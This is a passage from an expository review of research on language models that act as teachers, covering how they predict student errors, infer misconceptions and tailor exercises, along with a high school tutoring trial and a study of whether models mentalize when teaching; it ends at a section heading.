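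Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Teacher with Student Preferences for Tailored Training Data Generation*, ran about half of the swap, using distillation in place of explanations at test time. Their student was Gemma-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, and their teacher was Llama-3-70B. The method has four steps:

1. The teacher drafts practice questions and writes four explanations of each, in different styles.
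2. Each draft question, with one of its explanations, serves as the single worked example in the student's prompt while the student answers a set of 40 other questions. The share it gets right is the draft's score.
3. Liu and colleagues train the teacher on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring drafts, so that it becomes more likely to write the high-scoring kind.
4. The tuned teacher writes a fresh set of exercises, and they train the student on those.

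On Big-Bench-Hard, a collection of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, Gemma-2B scored 42.0% after training on the tuned teacher's exercises and 37.6% after training on the original teacher's, a difference of 4.4 points. Liu and colleagues made the same comparison with three students that the teacher had not been tuned to. Qwen1.5-1.8B gained 3.1 points from the tuning, CodeGemma-2B gained 2.5, and Gemma-7B, a larger model from Gemma-2B's family, gained nothing.

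So more than half of the benefit carried over to other small models, and none of it to a bigger one. That looks like tailoring to a level of ability, and Liu and colleagues also conclude that models of similar size share preferences. The remaining 1.3 to 1.9 points might be specific to Gemma-2B, but the students may also have differed in how much they had to gain. Separating these explanations would require tuning a second teacher to Qwen1.5-1.8B and testing it on Gemma-2B. Liu and colleagues had also used all three new students, among other models, to pick the 40 scoring questions, so the students weren't completely new.

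Their results also raise a doubt about how much explanations need tailoring. When only the explanations came from the tuned teacher, Gemma-2B scored 37.9%, barely above the 37.6% it got from the original teacher. When only the questions did, it scored 41.7%. Setting the right exercises accounted for nearly all of the gain. (The comparison is a little hard on explanations, because the original teacher's set already used the best-scoring of the four explanations for each question.)

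### Five rounds of teaching, then a test without help

In the experiments so far, Saha and colleagues' student models read an explanation of the question they were answering. To test whether the teaching transfers to unexplained questions, the researchers had the teacher explain some questions in advance, then had the students answer others without its help.

LLaMA-65B taught LLaMA-7B over five rounds. In each round, the teacher picked two questions by expected utility and explained them using the personalization prompt. Both questions, with the teacher's explanations and answers, then went into the student's prompt as worked examples. The student saw no human-written examples, and it answered the test questions by itself. Saha and colleagues also tested the student with examples that gave only a question and an answer, and with examples that included its own explanations. The table shows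 the student's accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across runs.

| Examples in the prompt | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 55.5 ± 2.3 | 56.0 ± 4.2 | 59.0 ± 4.2 | 57.4 ± 3.2 | 57.9 ± 2.7 |
| Student's explanations | 56.1 ± 4.2 | 55.3 ± 3.1 | 54.2 ± 2.0 | 53.9 ± 4.2 | 53.9 ± 3.7 |
| Teacher's explanations | 55.7 ± 2.4 | 60.8 ± 3.7 | 60.0 ± 2.7 | 59.8 ± 4.6 | 61.6 ± 1.3 |

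With ten examples, the student scored 3.6 points higher with the teacher's explanations than with none, and 7.7 points higher than with its own. The advantage over the student's own explanations is fairly convincing. The advantage over no explanations is suggestive, given the spreads, and was only 1 point with six examples. Almost all of the student's improvement came in the second round, and the next three rounds together added less than a point.

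The table leaves out an obvious comparison, the student's score with human-written examples. In the earlier experiments, LLaMA-7B scored 61.1% on StrategyQA with a few human-written worked examples in its prompt and no help from the teacher. After five rounds of teaching, without those examples, it scored 61.6%. The teacher's explanations made up for the loss of the human examples, which is useful where nobody has written any, but they left the student little better than it was with them.

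Part of the advantage over unexplained examples may also come from format. A student is more likely to write out its reasoning before answering if the examples in its prompt include explanations. But format can't account for the whole advantage, because the student did worse with its own explanations, which have the same format, than with none.

It is also unclear whether predicting the student's answers helped. The teacher used both of its mental models in every round, and Saha and colleagues report no comparison with randomly chosen questions or ordinary explanations, so ten sound explanations of any ten questions might have worked as well.

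The experiment shows modest transfer. The student did better on new questions from the same dataset by reading worked examples in its prompt. Its parameters didn't change, so it would lose the benefit without those examples. StrategyQA questions mostly share little factual content, which suggests that the student picked up a way of working through such questions more than any particular knowledge. The experiment didn't test whether the student would do better on another kind of question, or whether the gain would survive training or appear in a person. A later experiment, in which a teacher decides when to interrupt a student at work, found no transfer.

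Liu and colleagues provide some evidence on the related question of whether the teacher's knowledge of a student carries over to new subjects. They tuned the teacher on Big-Bench-Hard, then had it write exercises for four other benchmarks. Gemma-2B averaged 50.5% after training on these exercises and 49.5% after training on the original teacher's, but its score on one of the four benchmarks fell by 3 points. If the tuned teacher had learned anything general about Gemma-2B, that knowledge raised the average score by about one point.

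### When students learn from their own explanations

The student's own explanations lowered its accuracy in the multi-round experiment, and Saha and colleagues suggest that it may have been overfitting to its own poor reasoning. Zhao, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are In-context Teachers for Knowledge Reasoning*, found nearly the opposite. They study *in-context teaching*, in which the teacher's explanations serve as worked examples in the student's prompt and the student gets no help with the test questions. (They object that the 2023 experiment gave the student direct assistance with its test questions and so never measured generalization. This is fair to most of that experiment but overlooks the five rounds.)

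In the Self-Explain method, a model receives a few questions with their answers and explains how to reach each answer. These explanations become the worked examples in its prompt. On MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams, GPT-3.5 scored 57.5% with its own explanations and 55.6% with human-written ones. On StrategyQA, the scores were 58.5% and 56.1%.

The two results conflict less than they seem to because the experiments differed. Zhao and colleagues told the student the answer before asking for an explanation, and discarded explanations that didn't lead the student back to it. Saha and colleagues used the student's own predictions along with its explanations. They also chose questions by expected utility, which favors those the student does badly on by itself. If they used the same questions in all three conditions, the student was learning from examples that were likely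 its own mistakes.

Mistakes may not be the full explanation, though. Zhao and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 explain randomly chosen wrong answers and used those explanations as worked examples. Its accuracy fell by only 0.2 points on MedQA and 0.6 on StrategyQA, so the benefit a capable student gets from worked examples doesn't seem to come from the facts in them.

Zhao and colleagues think a student's own explanations help because of their phrasing. They borrow a hypothesis from research on human memory that people recall something more easily in a context like the one where they learned it. By analogy, a worked example should help most when it resembles the text the student was trained on, and the student's own explanations are a convenient sample of that style.

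To test whether explanations help because of their style or their fit to the student, the researchers paired each of five students with each of five teachers on MedQA. The best teacher depended on the student, which would not happen if some explanations were just better written. GPT-3.5 scored 57.5% with its own explanations and 51.2% with Llama2-7B's, while Llama2-7B scored 30.6% with its own and 18.1% with GPT-3.5's. Llama2-7B did better with no explanations (28.4%) than with those of the much stronger GPT-3.5.

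The benefit of tailoring seems to depend less on the student's exact identity. Four of the five students did best with their own explanations, but only by 0.4 to 1.1 points over the next best teacher's. Llama2-7B, for instance, scored 30.6% with its own explanations and 30.2% with those of Llama2-13B. The fifth student did slightly better with another model's explanations. Zhao and colleagues give no spreads for these figures. Like the results with Gemma-2B, the scores are consistent with a teacher gaining a lot by matching the student's general level and perhaps a little more by matching the individual student.

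Zhao and colleagues also found that a student tended to score higher when the teacher's explanations shared more wording with the student's own. This is only a correlation, so they tried to raise scores by bringing the teacher's wording closer to the student's. In *Teach-Back*, they train the teacher on the student's explanations of 500 questions and then have it write the worked examples. The name comes from a health care practice in which patients explain what they have understood and the doctor rephrases accordingly.

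Phi3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, scored 54.4% on MedQA with explanations Mistral-7B wrote before this training and 59.3% with those it wrote afterwards. The second score is higher than Phi3-mini reached with its own explanations (57.1%) or GPT-3.5's (57.7%). Mistral-7B also became a better teacher for GPT-3.5, a much larger model, and its explanations beat human-written examples by about 5 points. Llama2-7B was a less effective teacher even after Teach-Back, and Zhao and colleagues recommend trying Self-Explain first.

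The 4.9-point improvement for Phi3-mini is larger than any from the 2023 personalization prompt, but the baseline is the same teacher before it was trained on the student's explanations. Training on 500 medical explanations might improve a teacher no matter who wrote them. The trained teacher's explanations also helped more than the student's own, which is hard to credit to resemblance alone. Training Mistral-7B on Llama2-7B's explanations and then having it teach Phi3-mini would show how much of the gain depends on training the teacher with its own student's explanations.

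## Working out which misconception a student holds

The teachers described so far predict whether a student will answer correctly, but they don't identify the idea behind a wrong answer. That idea often determines what help the student needs. A student who says that 1/5 × 2/5 is 2/5 has probably carried over the rule for adding fractions, and so kept the shared denominator and multiplied only the numerators. A student who says that 1/2 + 1/4 is 2/6 has probably carried over the rule for multiplying, and so added the numerators and denominators separately. Children commonly make both mistakes, and more practice at multiplication would help only the first student.

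*Toward In-Context Teaching* (Ross and Andreas, 2024) introduces AdapT, a set of tests for teachers that have to discover a student's misconception while teaching. It also introduces AToM, a teacher that discovers the misconception by explicit calculation, and compares it with a 2023 version of GPT-4.

### Teaching by example

The teacher in AdapT can't explain anything. It can only set problems, and each round of the lesson has three steps:

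1. The teacher poses an input, such as 1/5 × 2/5.
2. The student guesses the output.
3. The teacher reveals the correct output.

The guess is the teacher's evidence about the student, and the student learns from the correct output as an example. The teacher tries to get the student to adopt the right *concept*, meaning the rule that turns every input into its correct output. AdapT measures transfer because a student with the right rule can also solve problems that the teacher never showed.

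There are three tasks. In the fractions task, the student learns to add and multiply fractions, and one type of student starts out wrong about addition and the other about multiplication. In the verbs task, the student learns which past-tense ending a verb takes, as in "played" or "fried". Each of the four types of student knows all but one of the four endings.

In the functions task, a mystery machine called wug returns a·x + b for some numbers x, where a and b are fixed, and "undefined" for the rest. One type of student starts with the wrong value of b, and the other is wrong about when wug returns "undefined".

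### How AToM infers the student's type

The simulated students in AdapT aren't language models. Each one is a probability distribution over possible rules, and it revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on new evidence. Write h for a rule and α for the student's type. The type sets the student's *prior*, P(h | α), which is its belief in each rule before the lesson starts. After n examples, each with an input x and a correct output y, the student's belief in a rule is

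P(h | examples, α) ∝ P(h | α) × P(y₁ | x₁, h) × … × P(yₙ | xₙ, h)

The symbol ∝ means that the beliefs still need rescaling to add up to 1. A student's belief in a rule grows when the rule fits the examples, but a student who starts out nearly certain of a wrong rule needs more examples to abandon it.

AToM knows the possible types and this formula, but not which type it is teaching. After each guess it does three things.

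1. It infers the type. For each type, it calculates how probable the student's guesses ŷ would have been, and it keeps the type that makes them most probable:

   α̂ = the α that maximizes Σ log P(ŷᵢ | xᵢ, earlier examples, α)

The formula includes the earlier examples because the student learns from them, so its tenth guess reflects nine rounds of teaching as well as its original misconception.

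2. It predicts what a student of type α̂ would believe after each example it could show next, using the student's own updating formula.

3. It shows the example (x, y) that leaves the student with the greatest belief in the correct rule, h*. In other words, it maximizes P(h* | examples so far, (x, y), α̂).

This is much like ranking questions by expected utility. The student's current belief in h* doesn't depend on which example comes next, so the example that leaves this belief highest also raises it most.

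This invented example uses simpler numbers than the experiment. A student is choosing between three rules. One is correct, one gets only multiplication wrong, and one gets only addition wrong. A type A student starts with 80% belief in the rule that gets multiplication wrong, and a type B student starts with 80% belief in the rule that gets addition wrong. Both start with 10% belief in each of the other two rules.

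The teacher asks for 1/5 × 2/5, and the student says 2/5. If students answer by picking a rule in proportion to their beliefs, a type A student gives this answer 80% of the time and a type B student 10% of the time, so AToM infers type A. The teacher then reveals that the answer is 2/25. Suppose the student allows for a misprint by multiplying its belief in each rule by 0.8 if the rule fits the example and by 0.2 if it doesn't, then rescaling so the beliefs sum to 1. The table shows its belief in the correct rule after this example and after one more.

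| Next example | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 25% | 11% |
| Another multiplication, 3/7 × 2/7 = 6/49 | 40% | 11% |
| An addition, 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 | 31% | 31% |

AToM shows the second multiplication because it predicts this will raise a type A student's belief by 15 points, compared with 6 for the addition. But if the student were really type B and had answered 2/5 by chance, the second multiplication would have almost no effect.

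AToM treats the most probable student type as certain, and it never sets a problem just to find out more about the student. Ross and Andreas say that more sophisticated versions could weigh all the types by their probability or give up some teaching to diagnose the student.

### Results with simulated students

AToM taught the simulated students almost as efficiently as a teacher that knew their type from the start. It also did better than a teacher that made the same calculations but picked a type at random and never changed it, so inferring the type helped.

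GPT-4 did better than random examples but worse than AToM. It also did worse than the calculating teacher with the randomly chosen type, even though Ross and Andreas supplied the correct output for every problem GPT-4 set, in case it got one wrong.

The comparison favors AToM because these students update their beliefs by the same formula AToM uses to predict them. AToM's near-perfect results show that a few guesses can reveal a student's type, and that knowing the type helps a teacher whose model of the student has the right form. Teachers of real students can't count on having such a model.

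Ross and Andreas also asked GPT-4 at the end of each lesson which type of student it had been teaching. It was right every time on verbs, 67% of the time on fractions and 53% of the time on functions, where random guessing would be right half the time. On functions, its accuracy was 64% after 10 rounds and then fell. By the end, the students had learned to answer correctly, so their recent guesses no longer showed the original misconception. GPT-4 seems to have relied too much on those recent guesses, whereas AToM's formula counts every guess.

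GPT-4 was better at teaching a student whose misconception it knew than at working out which misconception a student held. Suppose the function wug depends on whether x is greater than 2, but the student thinks the cutoff is 4. Only the whole numbers 3 and 4 expose the mistake, so a good teacher shows one of them early. GPT-4 tended to show such inputs early when Ross and Andreas told it the student's type. Without that information, it still showed them sooner than random choice would, but it chose much the same mix of examples for both types of student.

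### Results with people

Ross and Andreas then recruited people online with some programming experience to learn about wug in a ten-minute chat with a teacher. To give these learners a misconception, the researchers showed them a note from a fictional Dr. Smith containing one correct hint and one incorrect one, and warned them that she might be wrong. Each teacher taught five sessions for each of the 22 combinations of function and misconception.

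Participants could submit guesses about wug at any time, and their score depended on how much they got right and how early. People taught by AToM or GPT-4 scored about a third higher than those who saw random examples. Both differences were statistically significant, and the two teachers did about equally well. The benefit came entirely from people who were wrong about when wug was undefined, while those with the wrong value of b did not gain significantly from either teacher.

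GPT-4 matched AToM even though it correctly inferred which of the two types of misconception a person had only 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. AToM was right 71% of the time. Ross and Andreas suggest that GPT-4 instead relied on some information about which examples people find easy. It tended to start with small inputs and work upward, whereas AToM started with large ones because fewer rules can explain their outputs. Large inputs are efficient for a student that can compare thousands of rules at once, but a person would probably rather see wug(0), which gives b directly if wug is defined at 0.

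The researchers also gave AToM's inferences to GPT-4 as it taught. This combination beat random examples but did no better than AToM or GPT-4 alone. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that a better diagnosis would have made GPT-4 a better teacher. But the misconceptions were weak, since they came from a hint that students had read a few minutes earlier, with a warning that it might be wrong. A diagnosis might matter more for a belief that a person has held for years.

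### When nobody can list the misconceptions

AToM needs a list of the possible types of student and a formula for how each type answers. That is feasible for two types, but there are far more in school mathematics. Eedi, a collection of 1,857 multiple-choice questions, includes educators' descriptions of 2,587 misconceptions that could lead students to choose its wrong answers.

In *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, Ross and Andreas had language models generate the misconceptions instead. Their method, called MISTAKE, uses one model to infer a misconception from a wrong answer and another to work out what answer a misconception would produce. Both start as copies of Llama-3.1-8B. The method has five steps:

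1. A language model proposes three wrong answers to a question. If the question asks for the range of 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10, which is 27, one wrong answer might be 17.
2. The inference model suggests a misconception that would explain the answer, such as believing that the range is the largest number in the list.
3. The simulation model receives the question, the answer options and the misconception, and works out what the student would say.
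4. If this matches the wrong answer from step 1, the example gets extra weight in training. If the simulated student answers correctly, the method discards the example.
5. The researchers train both models on the examples, use them to generate new ones, and repeat the process for four rounds.

The check in step 4 favors specific misconceptions. "Does not subtract the smallest number from the largest" could explain almost any wrong answer to the range question, so the simulation model may not reproduce the particular answer that prompted it. But two models' outputs can match on a mistake that no child makes. Ross and Andreas therefore tested MISTAKE against wrong answers and misconceptions that were written by educators and were not in its training data.

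| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | With MISTAKE | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the wrong answer that a stated misconception leads to | 40.8% | 44.4% | 66.3% |
| Infer the misconception behind a wrong answer (score from 0 to 1) | 0.178 | 0.204 | 0.271 |
| Write wrong answers that match an educator's | 22.6% | 37.1% | 44.7% |

MISTAKE's gain on the first task is small. A model that ruled out the correct answer and picked at random among the three wrong ones would score about 33%, so 44.4% is not very impressive.

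On the second task, software ranks the misconceptions on the educators' list by how closely they match the model's description. The model scores 1 if the true misconception comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third, and so on to 25th place, with no score below that. An average of 0.204 means the true misconception was usually well down the ranking or outside the top 25. Some of the failures may be correct descriptions that the software didn't match, but a teacher relying on these inferences would probably often address the wrong misconception.

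The third task shows the largest gain, and the agreement check alone also raised GPT-4.1's score, from 44.7% to 49.0%. The task is useful for writing multiple-choice tests, but it is easier than diagnosis because the wrong answers only have to be plausible for some student. None of the three evaluations tested whether MISTAKE improves teaching.

### Why strong models make poor weak students

A teacher can also predict a student's mistakes by prompting a language model to imitate the student, as Saha and colleagues did with a few examples. But researchers mostly train models to give correct answers, and a model that can produce the correct answer has to avoid giving it when imitating a student who doesn't know it.

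*"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) compared models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils on reading comprehension questions. Pupils in the main comparison group answered 69% correctly. When prompted to answer as a typical fifth-grader who might make mistakes, GPT-5.4 scored 97% and Gemini-3.7-Flash scored 98%. Random guessing produced a spread of scores closer to the pupils' than any model did.

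The wording of the prompt may explain part of this. If most pupils get a question right, the right answer is also the typical one, so a model could follow the instruction and still score far above the class. Balog and Bakken got more realistic results by limiting the model's memory. The model first had to select a few statements from the text, then answer using only those.

*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) and *Take Out Your Calculators* used language models to estimate how hard questions are for students. The first found that models could not suppress their knowledge well enough to simulate struggling students, and that larger models did not reliably do better. Its prompts did not include examples of real students' errors, and such examples might have helped.

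*Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) reported more encouraging results. The best correlations between simulated students' results and the real difficulty of mathematics questions ranged from 0.75 to 0.82 across grades, and models that were weaker at mathematics mostly simulated students better. But the simulated and real students shared the same most common wrong answer on only 31% to 47% of questions, modestly above chance. Simulations like these could help a teacher choose which questions to explain, but they would help much less in deciding what the explanation should correct.

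A teacher also has to predict how the student will respond to help. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, asked seven models to play a student who had given a particular wrong answer, then gave them one of three kinds of feedback. *Targeted* feedback addressed the misconception behind the answer, *misaligned* feedback addressed a different misconception, and *generic* feedback said only that the answer was wrong. If F is the share of cases in which the simulated student switches to the correct answer, their measure of realism is

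selective flip score = F(targeted) − ½ × [F(misaligned) + F(generic)]

A simulated student scores 1 if it changes its answer only when feedback targets its misconception, and 0 if it responds equally to targeted, misaligned and generic feedback. When GPT-OSS-120B, one of the largest models, played the student, it corrected its answer to arithmetic problems 96% of the time after targeted feedback, 94% after misaligned feedback and 93% after generic feedback. No model scored above 0.14 on either dataset, and models that were better at solving the problems tended to score lower. A teacher that tested its hints on such a student would conclude that they all work and have no basis for choosing between them.

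Do and colleagues trained one small model on examples of selective behavior, which raised its score on arithmetic problems by 0.555. Another language model wrote those examples, though, and the study includes no comparison with real students. A child who made a careless slip might correct it after hearing only that the answer was wrong, so a score of 1 may not be the most realistic.

The finding that stronger models are worse at this seems to conflict with the MISTAKE results, in which GPT-4.1 was best at both solving the problems and simulating students' errors, but the tasks were different. In the MISTAKE evaluation, the model was given the misconception and had to work out where it led, which is itself a reasoning problem. Do and colleagues gave the model only the wrong answer, and Balog and Bakken gave it only a school grade. So a teacher may get better predictions from a strong model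 by telling it exactly what the student believes than by asking it to act like a weak student, though finding out what the student believes is still the hard part.

### A trial with high school students

In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether estimating a student's state helps people over a whole course. They taught Python to students at ten high schools in Taipei for about five months. All the students had the same lectures and the same GPT-4o-based chatbot, which gave hints but not answers. Half of the students, chosen at random, worked through practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard, while an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem for the other half.

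The algorithm doesn't look for particular misconceptions. It describes a student's progress in each module of the course with three numbers, which are how many attempts the student needs at first, the level at which this stops improving (c), and how fast the student learns (τ). If E is the number of attempts the student currently needs on an easy problem and d is the difficulty of the next problem, from 0 to 3, the algorithm assumes that

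E after the problem = c + (E − c) × exp(−τ × (1.2 + d))

Each problem closes part of the gap between E and c, and harder problems close more of it. The researchers designed this formula by hand, guided by data from a pilot study.

To estimate the three numbers, the algorithm starts with possible values taken from earlier students and gives more weight to those that best predict how many attempts the current student makes. A language model counts the attempts, ignoring those that only fix typos or formatting. The quality of the student's earlier conversations with the chatbot also helps set the initial weights. This method is close to AToM's inference of a student's type, except that it keeps all the possibilities instead of acting on just one. The algorithm then simulates the next ten problems and picks the difficulty that should best keep the problems matched to the student's ability.

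Chung and colleagues analyzed 770 of the 1,047 students who took part, leaving out those who had dropped out or whom they suspected of cheating, and some whose program was not comparable. On a final exam taken in person without digital devices, the students with personalized problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher. An effect of that size would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. Beginners gained 0.22 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing.

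This is better evidence of transfer than most experiments with language models provide, because human students took the exam without help at the end of a long course. The researchers equate the effect to six to nine months of schooling, but Chung told The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, that this was "not a perfect estimate". The outlet also noted that the students were volunteers, many highly motivated, and that the paper had not yet been peer reviewed.

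The gain may not have come from fitting the problems to each student. The personalized group did about the same number of problems but spent roughly twice as long on them, according to The Hechinger Report, and the problems were harder on average. In simulations that Chung and colleagues ran on pilot data, the algorithm gave fast learners problems with an average difficulty of 2.76 out of 3 and slow learners 2.68, compared with 0.80 for a fixed sequence. If it behaved similarly in the trial, its main effect may have been to give nearly everyone harder problems sooner.

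Chung and colleagues argue against this explanation using their pilot study, which set the difficulty at random. In the pilot, harder problems did not significantly improve exam scores overall and seemed to help mainly students with experience. The main trial, however, helped beginners. But the pilot analysis included only 28 students. A more direct test would give each student in a control group the sequence the algorithm chose for another student.

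The trial also personalized the exercises but not the explanations. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that nearly all of the benefit of their tuned teacher came from its questions. Chung and colleagues did randomly vary the chatbot's teaching instructions and found no meaningful difference in exam scores or engagement. But none of those versions used the algorithm's estimate of the student, so the trial didn't test whether explanations based on that estimate would have helped.

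## Whether models reason about the learner or follow rules of thumb

In the wug experiment, GPT-4 taught people about as well as AToM did, even though it identified their misconceptions barely better than chance. So a teacher can help without working out what the student believes. It may follow a rule of thumb, such as starting with small numbers, that suits most students. Following such a rule often produces results similar to those of reasoning about the student, except when the student doesn't fit the rule.

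In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) tried to tell from the advice teachers choose to give whether they reason about the learner or follow rules of thumb. To *mentalize* is to reason about what someone else knows or wants. The researchers took their task from an earlier study of human teachers so they could compare the models with people.

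### A student with an incomplete map

The student is a simple program, not a language model. It travels through a small graph, a set of points joined by one-way connections, moving straight or diagonally down from top to bottom and collecting the reward at each point it visits. It knows all the rewards but only some of the connections, and it takes the best route it knows. The teacher sees the whole graph and the one route the student took, then reveals a single connection. The student plans again with that connection added to its map.

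The instructions give an example with ten points, numbered 0 to 9. The rewards are in brackets.

| Row | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | | 0 (0) | |
| Second | 1 (2) | 2 (1) | 3 (0) |
| Third | 4 (0) | 5 (1) | 6 (0) |
| Bottom | 7 (3) | 8 (1) | 9 (0) |

The full map has 17 connections, linking each point to those directly and diagonally below it. The student goes 0-1-5-8 and earns 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 points. If the teacher reveals the connection from 5 to 7, written (5,7), the student can go 0-1-5-7 and earn 2 + 1 + 3 = 6.

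The teacher can't see the student's map, but it can work out that (5,7) is missing from it. The student went from point 5 to point 8, which earned it 1, when point 7 would have earned it 3. A student that takes the best route it knows would have used (5,7) if it had known about it.

But a teacher could also choose (5,7) without considering the student, by following the rule "reveal the connection whose two ends have the largest total reward". That total is 1 + 3 = 4 for (5,7) and at most 3 for every other connection. Giving the right advice on this graph is therefore no evidence that the teacher reasoned about the student.

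The study therefore needs graphs on which the two strategies lead to different choices. In an invented example, points 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8 are worth 3, 1, 1, 4 and 2, the other points are worth nothing, and the student takes the route 0-3-6-8, which earns 6. The reward rule picks (4,7), whose two points total 5. No route through (4,7) earns more than 5, so revealing it would not help this student. The best route on the full map is 0-3-5-7, which earns 7, so the student must lack (3,5), (5,7) or both. A teacher that reasons about the student would reveal one of those two.

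### The Bayes-optimal teacher

Harootonian and colleagues compare each teacher with an ideal one, the *Bayes-optimal teacher*, which infers the missing connection by *inverse planning*. Inverse planning works back from what someone did to what they probably knew or wanted when they planned it. The idea comes from cognitive science, where researchers use it as a formal account of how people understand each other (*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, 2025).

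Write T_L for the set of connections the student knows and ζ for the route it took. The ideal teacher first calculates how likely each possible map is, given the route:

P(T_L | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | T_L) × P(T_L)

Before the teacher sees the route, every map is equally likely. Afterwards, it can discard any map on which the student would have had a better route. For each connection x, it then calculates

U(x; ζ) = Σ P(T_L | ζ) × [V(T_L ∪ {x}) − V(T_L)]

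where the sum runs over all possible maps and V is the number of points the student can earn with a given map. In words, the teacher works out how many points x would add on each map the student might have, then averages these gains, giving more weight to the likelier maps.

In the first example, (5,7) adds 2 points on every map that fits the route, so its utility is 2. Revealing (4,7) helps only if the student already knows (1,4), since the two together open a route worth 5 points. The student can't know both, or it would have taken that route. It might know one, the other or neither, so the chance that (4,7) helps is about a third. Its utility is therefore about a third of a point. By the same reasoning, (1,4) has the same utility, and the other 14 connections add nothing.

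Saha and colleagues' teacher estimated the same kind of difference by imitating the student. The ideal teacher instead considers everything the student might know, which is practical only because 17 connections allow just 131,072 maps. (AToM infers a hidden fact about its student in a similar way, but settles on the single likeliest answer.)

Harootonian and colleagues also consider a range of less thoughtful teachers:

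- The *no-inverse-planning* teacher keeps every map on which the student's route was possible, even if a better route was available. It learns that the student knows the three connections it used, but nothing from the routes it didn't take. In the first example, it would think the student had a 50% chance of already knowing (5,7).
- The *prior-only* teacher ignores the route, so it gives every student on the same graph the same advice.
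- The *reward rule* scores a connection from s_i to s_j as R(s_i) + R(s_j), the sum of the rewards at its two ends. A *depth rule* prefers connections lower in the graph, and a third rule combines the two.
- Two further methods treat the graph as a puzzle with no student in it. One of them gives each connection the average number of points earned by all the complete routes that use it. This also ranks (5,7) first in the example, with an average of 5.

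Each strategy gives every connection a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

P(e) = exp(β × U(e)) / Σ exp(β × U(e′))

The number β measures how closely the teacher follows the strategy. When β is zero, the teacher chooses at random, and when it is high, the teacher almost always picks the highest-scoring connection. For each teacher, Harootonian and colleagues chose the β that made the teacher's actual choices most probable under the strategy. They then compared the strategies by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which falls as a strategy makes the teacher's choices more probable and rises with each adjustable number, such as β.

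### Models near the optimum, people in two groups

The researchers tested OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, along with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-Next. They ran each model about 30 to 40 times and treated each run as a separate teacher. Each teacher received 20 graphs and their mirror images in random order, and got no feedback on whether its advice had worked. Its score on a graph was the utility of the connection it chose divided by the utility of the best one available. In the first example, (5,7) would score 1 and (4,7) about 0.17.

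Most models scored close to the ideal teacher, and the Bayes-optimal strategy best fitted most models' choices. The exceptions were o3-mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, for which the best-fitting strategy varied between runs.

People were more divided. *Mentalizing and heuristics as distinct cognitive strategies in human teaching*, the earlier study, found that some participants taught as if they were reasoning about the student's knowledge while others taught as if they were following a simpler rule. Their scores accordingly fell into a higher and a lower group, and most of the models overlapped with the higher one. (*Nature Human Behaviour* has since accepted the study, according to the Niv Lab (2026), the Princeton group behind it.)

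The models also tended to score lower on the same graphs as people. For seven models, average scores on each graph correlated with people's at about 0.76 to 0.89. Two more had moderate correlations, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 4 Maverick had no significant correlation. A teacher that always chose the best connection would score 1 on every graph, so the correlation must come from the models' mistakes. It doesn't show that the models made those mistakes for the same reasons as people.

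Harootonian and colleagues suggest that people use rules of thumb because reasoning about a student takes effort, and that effort may not limit a language model in the same way. If they are right, a model with a tight limit on time or reasoning length should move toward simpler rules. The researchers propose testing this in a future experiment.

The task was easier than teaching real students because every teacher, human or machine, was instructed to assume that the student had taken the best route it knew. A teacher of real students has to find out how far that is true, since a tired or careless student might well ignore a connection they knew about. Teachers in the task also have to reveal something every time, so the task can't be used to detect a teacher that helps too often.

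### Marking what the student doesn't know

If some people teach by rules of thumb to save effort, asking them to think about the student first might improve their teaching. The earlier study tried this, and Harootonian and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models.

Each teacher practised for 15 rounds, seeing five graphs, then their mirror images, then the original five again, before taking a test on five new graphs. On each practice graph, some teachers first marked three connections that the student probably didn't know. Others marked three connections attached to the points with the largest rewards, and a third group marked nothing. No teacher marked anything on the test, where the reward rule produced bad advice on all five graphs. Half of the teachers had practised on graphs like these, and the other half on graphs where the reward rule worked.

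People who marked the unknown connections taught better, even on the test after the marking had stopped. Marking the large rewards made people more likely to use the reward rule. Among people who marked nothing, those who had practised on graphs where the reward rule worked did worse on the test.

When asked to mark connections the student probably didn't know, the models did well, tending to pick those that the Bayes-optimal calculation also ranked as likely to be missing. But they didn't reliably teach better on the test than models that had marked nothing. Several taught worse, especially after marking rewards, and some taught worse even during practice, immediately after the marking.

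Part of the reason may be that most of the models, unlike many people, were already close to the ideal teacher and had little room to improve. That can't explain why some models got worse. Harootonian and colleagues suspect that the models treated the marking as another instruction to follow, separate from the choice of what to teach.

The instructions may also have contributed to the worse teaching after reward marking. As printed in the paper, the worked example for marking rewards gives (4,8), (2,5) and (0,3) as the best three choices. The rewards at their ends add up to 2, 4 and 3, while three other connections in the same graph have totals of 5. The same three choices appear in an example for the other marking task, so this looks like a copying error. The models mostly marked high rewards anyway, but the error makes their worse teaching a little harder to interpret.

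Harootonian and colleagues caution people who build tutors that a prompt can produce a sensible statement about the student without improving what the teacher does next. They recommend tying the inference about the student closely to the teaching decision. Saha and colleagues' 2023 method already does this. The language model only makes the predictions, and a separate calculation ranks the questions by them, so the teacher's decisions always follow from its predictions.

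### What a good fit leaves open

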